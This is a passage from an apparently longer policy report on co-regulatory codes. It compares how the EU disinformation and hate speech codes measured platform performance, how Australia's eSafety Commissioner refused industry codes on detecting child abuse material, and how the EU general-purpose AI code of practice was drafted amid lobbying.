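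The signatories' working group and EDMO first cut the list of indicators to prevalence, sources and audience. That autumn, platforms offered data that did not allow satisfactory comparisons between them. They said they had done all they could within the time available and legal constraints. In January 2023 they agreed to consider hiring an outside contractor, and the working group chose TrustLab. Former executives of leading platforms had founded the company, according to *Monitoring disinformation online and the effectiveness of the Code of Practice* by CMPF, the research centre that led EDMO's work on the indicators. By the time the working group chose TrustLab, the plan had shrunk again. The signatories' web page for the Code of Practice on Disinformation, *Structural Indicators*, describes a pilot of two indicators, prevalence and sources, in Poland, Slovakia and Spain.

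Meta, YouTube, TikTok and LinkedIn commissioned and paid for the pilot. Nenadić and colleagues attribute its narrow scope to the very short timetable and the resources negotiated with the platforms. They also see an "inherent conflict of interest" in signatories evaluating the effectiveness of their own code.

Some of the areas that disappeared were hard to measure. EDMO's researchers later judged that the only feasible method for measuring the money made from disinformation was too limited to recommend, and studying audiences raises privacy problems. But platforms know how much they pay fact-checkers, so this figure would have been one of the easiest to report. Its disappearance counts against the idea that joint drafting keeps whatever is easy to count. The figure may have been dropped because it could embarrass platforms, but Mündges and Park found that EDMO's proposal partly duplicated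 reports the code already required, which could also explain it.

### The pilot study

TrustLab's results appeared about six months late, in September 2023, in the Code of Practice on Disinformation's *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence and Sources of Disinformation*. The company had no access to the platforms' internal data, so it could not draw random samples of posts and used each platform's search box instead.

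In each country, analysts collected 100 false or misleading claims in circulation, and added 30 new ones before each of two later rounds. For every round they drew 40 claims, turned them into search terms and entered these on each platform from newly created accounts. They kept up to five posts per search, which produced 6,155 different posts over six weeks. Analysts then judged whether each post was false or misleading, whether anyone could check it and how much harm it might do.

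The main measure was "discoverability", the share of these search results that contained misinformation or disinformation. It was 43 per cent on Twitter, 31 per cent on Facebook and 8 per cent on YouTube. The share also varied by country. On Facebook, it was 50 per cent in Slovakia and 19 per cent in Spain.

TrustLab also compared how often users reacted to, commented on or shared each kind of post. False or misleading posts on Twitter received about twice as much engagement as other posts. On TikTok they received about a twentieth as much, but a few very popular posts in Slovakia probably explain much of that gap.

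Discoverability is a poor guide to what most people see, because they usually scroll through a feed rather than search for conspiracy theories. TrustLab had proposed testing feeds as well, but the budget was too small. It defended using searches by citing a study which found that extremist videos on YouTube mainly reach people who look for them. It also pointed out that vaccine misinformation can be measured as a share of all posts or of posts about vaccines, and that both measures are meaningful. The two shares can be very different. If one post in a thousand was about vaccines and a tenth of those were false, false vaccine posts would make up one in 10,000 of all posts.

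The pilot also could not show whether the code was working. Its three rounds were two weeks apart, too close together to reveal a trend, and there was no earlier measurement to compare them with.

Counting the sources of disinformation required even more judgement. An account usually had to have posted at least three pieces of misinformation and either have a large following or post often on one topic. A second review then decided whether it counted as a source. TrustLab put the industry standard for a large following at about 20,000 followers. It set its own threshold at 10,000 because the countries were small, then lowered it to 5,000 after analysts found that few accounts reached it.

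### Later measurements

TrustLab repeated the exercise around the 2024 European elections, and the Code of Practice on Disinformation's *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence of Misinformation and Sources of Disinformation* (2024) reports the results. This round added France but no longer covered X (formerly Twitter), which had left the code. Of 18,385 posts, 22 per cent contained misinformation, and the share ranged from 9 per cent on YouTube to 44 per cent on Facebook. The platforms again paid for the study, although TrustLab says it developed the method and analysed the results without their input.

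Facebook's share had been 31 per cent a year earlier, but the rise does not show that Facebook got worse, because the countries, search terms, method of collecting posts and political events had all changed. The definition of a disinformation source had changed even more. In 2023 a large following counted as a sign of one, whereas in 2024 having fewer than 100 friends or followers did. TrustLab classified 652 of 10,654 accounts, or 6 per cent, as disinformation actors. The share would have been about 10 per cent if it had included the accounts it rated "likely".

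The most informative new figure came from TrustLab, which found no warning label, fact-check link or other visible action on 95 per cent of the posts it judged to contain misinformation. Unlike the platforms' own totals, this figure is a proportion of the misinformation found. It probably understates the platforms' efforts, since a search cannot find deleted posts and outsiders cannot see when a platform has shown a post to fewer people. But it suggests that users rarely saw a warning.

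*Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025), from a consortium led by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, was a more ambitious measurement. It covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in the spring of 2025. The European Media and Information Fund, to which Google has contributed, paid for the project. The researchers collected about 2.6 million posts using keywords on five contested topics, including health, migration and the war in Ukraine. Half the keywords were neutral, such as "Covid-19", so that the collection would include ordinary news.

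They then drew 500 posts for each platform in each country, or 12,000 in all. A post with a million views was 100 times as likely to be chosen as one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers sorted the posts into categories, and a second fact-checker reviewed a random fifth of them. The researchers calculated prevalence as

P = M / (M + C + U) × 100

where M is the number of posts containing misinformation or disinformation, C the number of credible posts and U the number that nobody could verify, such as opinions. The formula leaves out irrelevant posts. It also leaves out abusive posts and "borderline" ones, which support a misleading story without making a false claim. If a sample of 500 had 60 false posts, 200 credible, 140 unverifiable, 50 abusive or borderline and 50 irrelevant, prevalence would be 60 out of 400, or 15 per cent.

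Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) repeats the first measurement with posts from October 2025. The table below shows both rounds alongside TrustLab's pilot.

| Platform | Search results, 2023 (TrustLab) | Posts weighted by views, spring 2025 (Science Feedback) | Posts weighted by views, October 2025 (Science Feedback) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
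| TikTok | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Facebook | 31% | 13% | 15% |
| X (Twitter) | 43% | 11% | 11% |
| YouTube | 8% | 8% | 12% |
| Instagram | 24% | 8% | 8% |
| LinkedIn | 9% | 2% | 1% |

X looks by far the worst in the first column, but TikTok does in the other two. Some of this difference may reflect real change between 2023 and 2025, or the addition of France. But the ranking also depends on the measure, so a regulator that used only one might pursue the wrong platform. The 2025 figures apply to widely viewed posts on contested public issues, after the researchers removed celebrity gossip, sport and the like, so they do not mean that a quarter of everything on TikTok is false.

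Science Feedback also found that accounts which repeatedly post misinformation get more engagement per follower than credible accounts on almost every platform. By October 2025 the ratio on X was about ten to one. On YouTube, 81 per cent of the low-credibility channels eligible to earn money appeared to be doing so, compared with 90 per cent of high-credibility channels. Monetisation was one of the areas the working group had set aside in 2022. The researchers could get no monetisation data on four of the six platforms.

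The project showed that outsiders could estimate prevalence across platforms, though experts had to judge thousands of posts. The lack of such an estimate before 2025 was therefore mainly due to money and access to data, rather than a lack of know-how.

But joint drafting cannot fully explain the poor access. The researchers had asked all six platforms for random samples of posts under Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act, a binding law. Only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube eventually let the researchers collect posts through their programming interfaces. For the other three platforms, the team had to rely on search functions and third-party tools.

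### Withdrawals, conversion and audits

On 13 February 2025 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, turned the code into a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, effective 1 July. Signing remains voluntary, and under the Act joining a code does not in itself amount to compliance. But the Commission can now use the code as a benchmark for judging whether a very large platform is doing enough to reduce the risks it creates.

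Several platforms gave up commitments as the conversion approached. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos, and that it would leave the code's fact-checking commitments before the conversion. Science Feedback reports that other platforms also cut back fact-checking, staff or support for research around this time. The Commission's 2021 guidance said that signatories should not, in principle, opt out of commitments relevant to their services and should publicly justify any opt-out, but the Commission had no means of stopping them.

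The timing fits the cost hypothesis, since firms dropped duties just before those duties gained legal weight. But a new US administration hostile to European rules on online speech also took office in these months, and many observers attributed the platforms' retreat to political pressure in the United States. Both explanations could be true, because a company under pressure at home has more reason to avoid a promise that European regulators could hold against it.

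The conversion did strengthen verification. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and the audits cover commitments under codes of conduct. Auditors can examine internal records, so they could check, for example, whether LinkedIn had counted its fake followers properly. This partly fills the gap left in 2018, when the signatories failed to find an outside reviewer. But auditors check only the commitments that a platform has accepted, so Google's withdrawal left its fact-checking outside any audit of the code. A platform can also meet all its remaining commitments while its users see more disinformation than before.

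### The missing definition of success

EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels non-profit that studies disinformation, argued in July 2026 that the code had never defined success. This is largely right. The structural indicators were supposed to show whether the code was "reducing the spread of online disinformation", so the intended direction of change was clear. But Commitment 41 set no target level or deadline, and there was no baseline from before the code. Even if TikTok's figure had been 15 per cent instead of 25, nobody could have said whether the code had met its goal.

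In its 2020 assessment, the Commission credited the first version of the code with setting up a regular dialogue between platforms and regulators, and with making platforms' policies more open to scrutiny. Before 2018, the public had much less information about those policies. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission said the EU's strategy was to make platforms more transparent and accountable, rather than to ban disinformation, in order to protect freedom of expression. On this view, reports and advert libraries are a large part of what the code was meant to achieve. A numerical target for false posts could also do harm, because a platform could meet it by deleting lawful opinions along with the false posts.

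Disinformation is hard to define and to count. The code's original definition covered false or misleading claims that someone can check, but only if the people spreading them wanted to make money or mislead others on purpose, and only if the claims could harm the public. A fact-checker can often establish that a post is false, but can rarely tell from the post why someone shared it. TrustLab tried to infer intent from signs such as repeated posting and manipulated images, and admitted that this left "ample room for subjectivity". Platforms also define disinformation differently, so if each applied its own definition, the one with the strictest rules might report the most disinformation.

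Science Feedback avoided having to prove intent by counting all false or misleading posts that might cause public harm. The 2022 code had already extended its definition to cover misinformation, so this count stayed within its scope. The difficulty of proving intent is a good reason not to count disinformation in the strict sense, but it doesn't explain why the signatories had no usable estimate of false content for three years after the 2022 code.

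Prevalence on TikTok rose by about five percentage points between Science Feedback's two rounds, but two measurements about six months apart cannot separate the code's effect from that of events in the news. A longer series would help, especially if it covered both platforms that had signed a given commitment and platforms that had not. The signatories' working group planned to measure structural indicators twice a year, but Science Feedback's project had funding for 18 months. Nenadić and colleagues recommend that an independent research body take the measurements, with funding for several years, perhaps from a common fund that all relevant signatories would pay into or from fines under the Digital Services Act.

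## What happened in other platform codes, and when a regulator refused the draft?

Unlike the disinformation code, which had many indicators but no target, the EU's 2016 code of conduct on illegal hate speech had one simple measure with a target. Industry associations drafted Australia's online safety codes, but a regulator could refuse a draft and write binding rules herself, and she refused two drafts in 2023.

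### One number for hate speech

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed the hate speech code with the European Commission in May 2016. The main commitment in the three-page code was to review most notices of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove the content if necessary. In *The European Commission's Code of Conduct for Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online*, Bukovská (2019) reports that national governments saw the text only a few days before its launch, and that two digital rights groups walked out of the talks. She also found that much of the code formalised what the companies already did, such as letting users flag posts and working with "trusted reporters". This overlap fits the existing-practice hypothesis, although the first test showed the companies were not yet meeting the 24-hour target.

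The code itself contained no system for checking compliance. The Commission added one a few months later, as Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, recounts. It drew on a German project in which jugendschutz.net, a non-profit with federal funding, had timed platforms' responses and counted removals. The measures therefore came from outside the companies. A typical round works like this:

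1. For about six weeks, organisations that combat hate speech look for posts they consider illegal under national law.
2. They report each post as an ordinary user would.
3. If the platform ignores the report, they can send it again through a channel reserved for trusted organisations.
4. They record how quickly the platform reviewed the post, whether it removed it and whether it replied.
5. The Commission combines the records and publishes the results.

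Twelve organisations took part in the first round, and 36 took part in the seventh, in 2022, when they sent 3,634 notices. The table gives the averages from the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) and its earlier factsheets.

| Results published | Notices reviewed within 24 hours | Reported content removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| 2017 | 51% | 59% |
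| 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The Commission credited the code with the early improvement. Companies had hired more reviewers, and YouTube had increased its number of trusted organisations specialising in hate speech from 10 to 46. But Bukovská points out that the removal rate measures only how often a platform and the organisations agree. The rate could rise because organisations learn which posts a platform will delete, or because platforms want to look cooperative during the test.

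The later decline of 26 percentage points in two years did not breach the code, which asked companies to review a majority of notices within 24 hours. Every tested company still met that target, including Twitter, the slowest in 2022, which reviewed 54 per cent in time. The code set no target for removals, which made sense because some of the reported posts may have been lawful.

### What the number left out

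The European Commission warned in its 2022 factsheet that the monitoring figures did not show how common hate speech was. The monitoring also covered only a few thousand notices, a tiny part of the platforms' work. According to the Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019), Facebook removed 4 million pieces of content under its hate speech policies in the first quarter of 2019.

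The same assessment describes one attempt to measure something closer to the harm. Researchers from the network Vox-Pol followed about 175 "haters" in several member states. The group posted 60,000 hateful tweets in 2016, but its output later fell to 7,400. Because the study tracked the same people, it could not show whether they had moved to another website or whether others had taken their place.

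Every test began with a report, so the results covered only reported posts. This gap grew as platforms automated their searches. By early 2019, software had flagged 65 per cent of the content Facebook removed. A platform could answer every notice within an hour even if its software missed most of the hate speech on the site.

The number also did not reflect wrongful removals, so a platform that deleted every reported post would have scored 100 per cent. In the first three months of 2019, Facebook received 1.1 million appeals against its hate speech decisions and restored 130,000 pieces of content. The 2016 code did not commit platforms to letting users appeal.

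The companies also knew roughly when the tests would take place. One participant told Michalon that nobody in the relevant departments took sick leave or holidays during the testing period. A Commission official accepted that companies probably knew a test was under way but doubted that this affected how they treated hate speech.

To check, several groups of civil society organisations used EU money to run "shadow" tests at other times. Platforms mostly removed less content within 24 hours in these tests than in the official ones. The gap isn't a reliable measure of how much platforms changed their behaviour for the official tests, because the shadow tests often covered different countries, and responses varied enormously by country. In one set of tests, platforms assessed 98 per cent of reported content in Estonia and Slovakia but 2 per cent in Romania. Still, a later project that monitored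 platforms continuously in 2023 and 2024, with more than 1,700 cases per platform, found that most fell well short of the code's target.

### What changed in 2025

The Commission and the companies renegotiated the code between March 2023 and mid-2024. They again excluded civil society organisations, although the Digital Services Act provides for such groups to help draw up codes of conduct. The Commission also cancelled the official test in 2023. An official told Michalon this was because of the revision, and someone from a civil society organisation said the Commission had not wanted to put "extra pressure" on the companies during the talks. If so, negotiating the code with the firms interrupted measurement of how well they were following it. The next official test did not start until November 2025, three and a half years after the previous one.

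The revised code became part of the Digital Services Act framework in January 2025, with twelve signatories. It kept the old threshold of reviewing half of all notices within 24 hours, even though the average had been above 60 per cent in every official round since 2018. The main gain was that the Digital Services Act's yearly audits now cover the commitments of the seven largest signatories. All signatories also submit assessments of their own performance.

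When the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services approved the text, they only encouraged signatories to report more informative measures. The measures listed in the European Commission's *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +* (2025) include the results of platforms' actions, data for each country and type of hatred, and the number of people illegal content reached before its removal. The public would learn much more about harm from reach before removal than from review times, and platforms already log views.

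Only five of the twelve signatories received any notices in the first test under the new code. The Commission concluded in *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) that the platforms had kept their commitment to review most notices within 24 hours. The International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), which coordinated the organisations, published its own figures in *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026).

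| Platform | Notices reviewed within 24 hours | Content removed after an ordinary user's report |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instagram | 82% | 39% |
| TikTok | 77% | 62% |
| Facebook | 72% | 60% |
| X | 55% | 53% |
| YouTube | 20% | 27% |

On these figures, YouTube missed the target by a wide margin. INACH did not count 74 per cent of YouTube's notices as reviewed because the platform gave no sign of having assessed them. The Commission reported that every tested platform except X considered a significant share of the cases disputed or mistaken, often because organisations had used the wrong reporting channel. Even a simple figure like this depends on which notices are counted and how to treat those with no sign of assessment.

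Removal is hard to define too. INACH's members found that X often hid a post in one country but left it visible elsewhere. The Commission also changed its method so much that the 2025 results cannot be added to the earlier series.

Appeals give some evidence about the quality of platforms' decisions, which review times do not measure. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and platforms. Euronews (2026) reported that it had overturned 83 per cent of TikTok's decisions and 58 per cent of YouTube's in the cases it examined where the platform had left up possible hate speech. Users appeal only when they disagree, so the error rate across all decisions is probably much lower.

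### How Australia's regulator refused two codes

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 has industry associations draft codes for eight sections of the online industry. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can register a draft only if it provides "appropriate community safeguards". A registered code is mandatory even for companies that decline to sign it. If the Commissioner refuses a draft, she can write a binding industry standard in its place.

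In April 2022 the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, asked six associations to draft codes on the most harmful material, including child sexual abuse and pro-terror material. They submitted drafts that November. In her *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023), sent in February, she explained measure by measure why the code for messaging services was likely to fail. She also said she intended to write a standard for any section whose code she refused.

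The industry associations submitted revised codes on 31 March 2023. Australia's eSafety Commissioner accepted five, covering social media, app stores, web hosting, internet access and equipment. She sent the code for search engines back because it didn't deal adequately with generative AI, and registered a new version in September. She refused the other two codes, one for email, messaging, dating and gaming services, and one for most apps and websites, along with online storage such as Apple's iCloud and Microsoft's OneDrive.

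### The duty to look for known abuse images

The main dispute was over "known" child abuse material, meaning images and videos already verified by specialists at an organisation that may lawfully view them. Services usually find copies by hash matching. Software turns each verified file into a digital fingerprint, or hash, and adds it to a database. A service then computes the hash of each new upload and checks it against the database. Nobody at the service has to look at users' other photos, but the method cannot find material whose hash is not in the database.

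Companies could already do this. The Commissioner noted that more than 200 organisations used PhotoDNA, one of the main tools. According to iTnews' *eSafety lays out industry standards enforcing online message and file scans*, she put its false positive rate at one in 50 billion. At that rate, checking 10 billion innocent images would produce an average of 0.2 false matches.

The table compares what the industry drafts required with what the standards she later wrote require. The messaging entries come from the November 2022 draft, and the storage entries come from the March 2023 text that she refused.

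| Issue | Industry draft | Commissioner's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Known material on messaging services | Only very large, higher-risk services must detect and remove it. Encrypted services and "closed" ones, such as those on phone networks, are exempt. | Higher-risk services of any size must detect and remove it, as must types of service that the standard classifies in advance. |
| Known material in online storage | Storage services have no duty to look for it. | The duty extends to storage services. |
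| New abuse material | Storage services have no duty to invest in disrupting or deterring it. | The draft standards address this exemption too. |
| Technical limits | Storage services that consider themselves unable to review content need not enforce their own policies. | Providers need not do what is technically infeasible or not reasonably practicable, or weaken their systems' security. |

The associations had improved the messaging code by March, but the eSafety Commissioner (2023) refused it, explaining that email and some partly encrypted messaging services still had no duty to detect known material.

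The storage exemption is the clearest case of firms resisting a duty they could measure and carry out. According to the eSafety Commissioner's *Summary of Reasons* (2023), she suggested a detection duty, and the associations replied that they could not agree "due to privacy concerns and key differences in service offerings". She answered that hash matching protected privacy and that some major storage services already used it.

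She also objected to letting a service decide whether it was capable of reviewing content. A company could cite its existing design to justify doing nothing, even if a feasible change would fix the problem. And a service that cannot inspect a file can still warn the file's owner. The code required storage services to have procedures for handling breaches of their policies, but services that considered themselves incapable did not have to use them. The usual weakness of documentation measures is that firms can have procedures without using them, and this code explicitly allowed that.

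In her February letter, the Commissioner pointed out that the messaging draft fell short of voluntary principles on child abuse that Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had already endorsed. Those principles included identifying new abuse material, whereas the draft called for investment only in support of its existing duties. Companies may have been willing to promise more when a regulator could not enforce the promise.

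### Encryption, privacy and what the Commissioner conceded

The privacy objection was stronger for encrypted messages than for storage. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company's servers have no readable image to match. Software on the user's phone could check the image before encrypting it, but critics regard this as a security weakness and a form of surveillance. In *EFA's open letter*, Pane wrote for Electronic Frontiers Australia that the standards could undermine the privacy and security of both encrypted messages and stored files.

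Inman Grant had acknowledged in February 2023 that encryption limited the technologies a service could use. She argued that encrypted services still had other options. WhatsApp, for instance, already scanned profile pictures and group names, which it does not encrypt.

The finished standards allow for these limits. Leonard (2025), in *Encryption and Online Safety*, quotes an official description of the duty to detect and remove known material as applying "where it is technically feasible and reasonably practicable". Providers do not have to build a "systemic weakness" or "systemic vulnerability" into a service. After parliamentary scrutiny, the Commissioner published further explanations of how the standards protect end-to-end encryption. The Commissioner's own rules thus include exceptions similar in purpose to some that the firms had wanted, but hers depend on what is feasible, while the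 industry drafts had exempted whole categories of service.

DIGI (2024), an association of digital companies, also objected that the draft standards differed considerably from the registered codes, often without a clear reason. A company that runs both a social network and a messaging service would have to apply different rules to similar activities. Writing some rules with industry and others without it can create this problem even if each set is sensible.

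### What a credible threat achieved

The Australian case supports the idea that firms accept more when a regulator can act without them. Six of the eight industry-drafted codes eventually passed, and the one for social media requires higher-risk services to detect known child abuse and pro-terror material. It is unclear how much the threat of the regulator acting alone contributed, because many large social networks already used hash matching and could have met the duty at little extra cost.

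The threat of a standard also failed twice. The associations knew what the Commissioner wanted and that she intended to write a standard, but they did not extend detection to storage. They may have sincerely objected to scanning private files. They may also have preferred to have a regulator impose the duty, so that companies would not have to tell customers they had agreed to it. Or they may have hoped to win a softer version in the consultation on the standards, much as the polluter in Glachant's model can lobby for a weaker law.

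The first five codes came into force in December 2023, but the two standards that replaced the refused drafts took effect only on 22 December 2024. For that year, storage and messaging services had neither the weaker industry code nor the stronger standard. AustLII's *Online Content and Services* notes that the Commissioner planned to focus on education, with little enforcement, for the standards' first six months. A regulator facing a fast-moving risk might reasonably accept a flawed code to avoid such a gap.

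Even without the firms' agreement, the eSafety Commissioner did not set a minimum share of abuse images that a service must find. Her *Fact sheet* (2024) describes a duty to have "appropriate systems, processes and technologies". A minimum share would be hard to check because nobody knows how many such images a service holds. In 2024 she used a separate power to order Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and WhatsApp to answer questions about child sexual exploitation every six months for two years.

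The regulator was no longer bargaining over the text, but she still imposed firmer duties where detection was more reliable, which suggests that measurability matters whoever writes the rules. She insisted that companies detect known abuse images. For new ones, which no database contains, she asked them to invest in better tools, because in many cases nobody had effectively tested and deployed the existing tools at scale.

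This limits what the case can show about catastrophic AI risks. When the associations left out storage, Inman Grant could point to verified databases, widely available tools and companies already using them. A regulator who wanted AI firms to test for loss of control would have no comparable database of known cases and no agreed method to impose. The regulator could still refuse a code that ignored the risk, but the replacement standard might have to start with investment in finding a method, as the duty on new abuse images does.

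## Who could change the text of the EU AI code?

In Australia, industry associations wrote the drafts and a regulator decided whether to accept them. For the EU AI code, thirteen independent experts wrote the text and about 1,000 participants could comment on it, but only model providers could attend separate workshops with the experts. Campaigners accuse the Commission of giving those firms too much influence, while Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model providers.

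### Thirteen experts and 1,000 participants

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and held the opening meeting online on 30 September. Participants included model providers, businesses that build on their models, copyright holders, civil society groups and academics, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a web page from the drafting period. Member states followed the work through the AI Board.

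The AI Office also appointed the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, who led four working groups. Werner (2024), in *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports that one group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered risk assessment, technical risk mitigation, and internal risk management.

The chairs wrote each draft themselves. After each one, they met the working groups, held workshops with providers, collected written comments and reported back to all participants before writing the next version. They sometimes asked for participants' views in live polls.

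| Stage | Date | Written submissions |
|---|---|---:|
| Consultation before drafting | Closed in September 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Open until 30 March |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | No public comment round |

The counts come from the chairs' own account, which the European Commission (2025) published with the third draft. The chairs wrote that the AI Office had selected them for their expertise, experience and independence, including "absence of financial interests". They also called the feedback on earlier drafts "insightful and instructive". No firm could formally veto a sentence, but readers can't tell from the number of submissions whose comments the chairs acted on.

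### Workshops that other participants could not attend

The Commission held separate workshops for providers because they were the code's "main addressees". The first was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out, and the fourth round was in late March 2025. Providers could therefore talk to the chairs before other participants had a draft to read, although everyone had been able to answer the consultation.

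Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two non-profits that campaign against corporate lobbying, investigated the process and published their findings in April 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobby papers. It names fifteen US companies among the firms reportedly invited to the workshops, nearly half of the total. They include Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 other organisations had no access. Sources told the investigators that these organisations never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them.

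The other participants met the chairs in large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance on the platform Slido and voted on which ones they wanted answered, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said participants could otherwise react only with emojis. The European Commission says participants could also give spoken feedback. Both accounts can be true, because according to the investigation, people had to apply for speaking slots, sometimes before seeing the document under discussion.

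Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. Van der Geest said the organisers told them at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible. Many of these groups relied on one or two people to follow the whole process, so short deadlines hurt them more than they hurt companies with large policy teams. Reporters Without Borders walked out, but others stayed because they feared the code would become even weaker without them.

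Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the charge. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* quotes him as saying that nobody received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of provider-only workshops. A better defence is that Article 56 gives providers a larger role than other participants. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, said the arrangement might be a compromise in which the Commission included civil society, which it had no legal duty to do, and gave providers direct access in return.

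Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. It was right about the headcount, since providers were a small minority of the 1,000 participants. But the chairs did not decide by vote, and a long conversation with them probably had more influence than one of several hundred written submissions.

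*Coded for Privileged Access* is a campaign document and argues throughout that the firms were weakening the code. Its main finding about access still holds, because the Commission itself announced the separate workshops. Its claims about missing minutes and sidestepped questions are weaker because they rely on unnamed sources.

### The consultants and the Ombudsman

Outside consultants also helped to run the process, as MLex's *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* reported early on. The AI Office hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had ties to model providers:

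- Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024.
- Accenture, which sells services based on the large providers' technology, had bought Intellera in April 2024.
- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written submissions for the drafters. The consultants did not write the code, but a biased summary could have affected the text without anyone noticing. The investigation presents no example of one. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be problematic from a democratic point of view.

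In June 2025 the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected any bidder with a commercial interest in the rules (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. When she described her three ongoing AI inquiries in spring 2026, none was about the consultants (The Brussels Times, *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*).

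### Four months without a public draft

The public could read three drafts within four months, then waited another four months, from 11 March to 10 July 2025, for the final code. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the think tank European Policy Centre, reports that experts in the working groups noticed a distinct loss of transparency around the third draft. They said transparency had not been a problem at the start.

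Shortly before the code was published, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of allowing a few leading US companies, but not other participants, private meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Oueslati worked on the AI Act at The Future Society, a non-profit.

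Five members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, made a similar complaint after the code was published. According to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they objected that "most providers reportedly received the full text" of the final draft, while the Commission had not consulted Parliament on significant late changes. The legislators were passing on what they had heard, but Nemitz and Oueslati had made much the same claim before publication. If both accounts are right, providers could object to particular sentences that civil society groups had not yet seen.

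The US government was pressing the Commission too. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that EU regulation could "kill" the technology. The Trump administration also threatened tariffs on governments that taxed or fined large US technology companies. In April the Commission confirmed that the US Mission to the EU had sent it a letter opposing the code. Bloomberg reported that the mission had called the code too burdensome and pushed for a pause in carrying out the AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models still went ahead on schedule. It is harder to tell whether US pressure softened the code, because Washington and the firms wanted changes in the same direction.

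Torchio and Goodger found that providers had won significant concessions, particularly in the last few months of drafting, but that the Commission had "for the most part, skilfully managed" the process. They called the result an acceptable compromise. They rely on the campaigners' investigation for the claim of privileged access, so their brief is not independent confirmation of it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, objected that the final text was overly prescriptive and that some of the copyright provisions had got worse.

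Changing the code after publication proved difficult. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code seemed to exempt providers, in some circumstances, from recording energy use that the Act requires them to document. The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend it. In February 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Anjinho, opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain this position (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). She closed the inquiry in October (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). If the Commission is right, a concession in the final text could survive until the next review, which Torchio and Goodger expected by 2027 at the latest.

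### The threat not to sign

Firms could not veto the text, but they could refuse to sign it. Meta's top lobbyist said in early 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. An unnamed civil society representative told the campaigners that the code would be "a joke" without the large firms' signatures, and that the drafters so wanted to give these firms "enough to get them to sign".

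The threat of not signing was fairly weak in law, because a firm that refused would still have to meet every duty in the Act. At the start, the European Commission (2024) had also reminded participants of its fallback power, and in 2025 it could still have given the code general validity without the companies' signatures.

The firms' real leverage was political. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some in the EU had made large technology companies' signatures "the currency of the Code's success", partly to look friendly to innovation and partly to calm relations with Washington. The Commission also had a practical reason to want signatures, because a regulator with few staff can check firms against one shared code more easily than against a different method for each. When the code appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, invited every provider to sign and described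 the code as "aligned with their needs".

Most of the leading Western developers signed the code. Euronews counted 26 companies on the first list, published on 1 August 2025. The current list, on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An older Commission version had 28. Eight little-known firms have since disappeared from it and one has joined, so the shorter list doesn't reflect withdrawals by the large developers.

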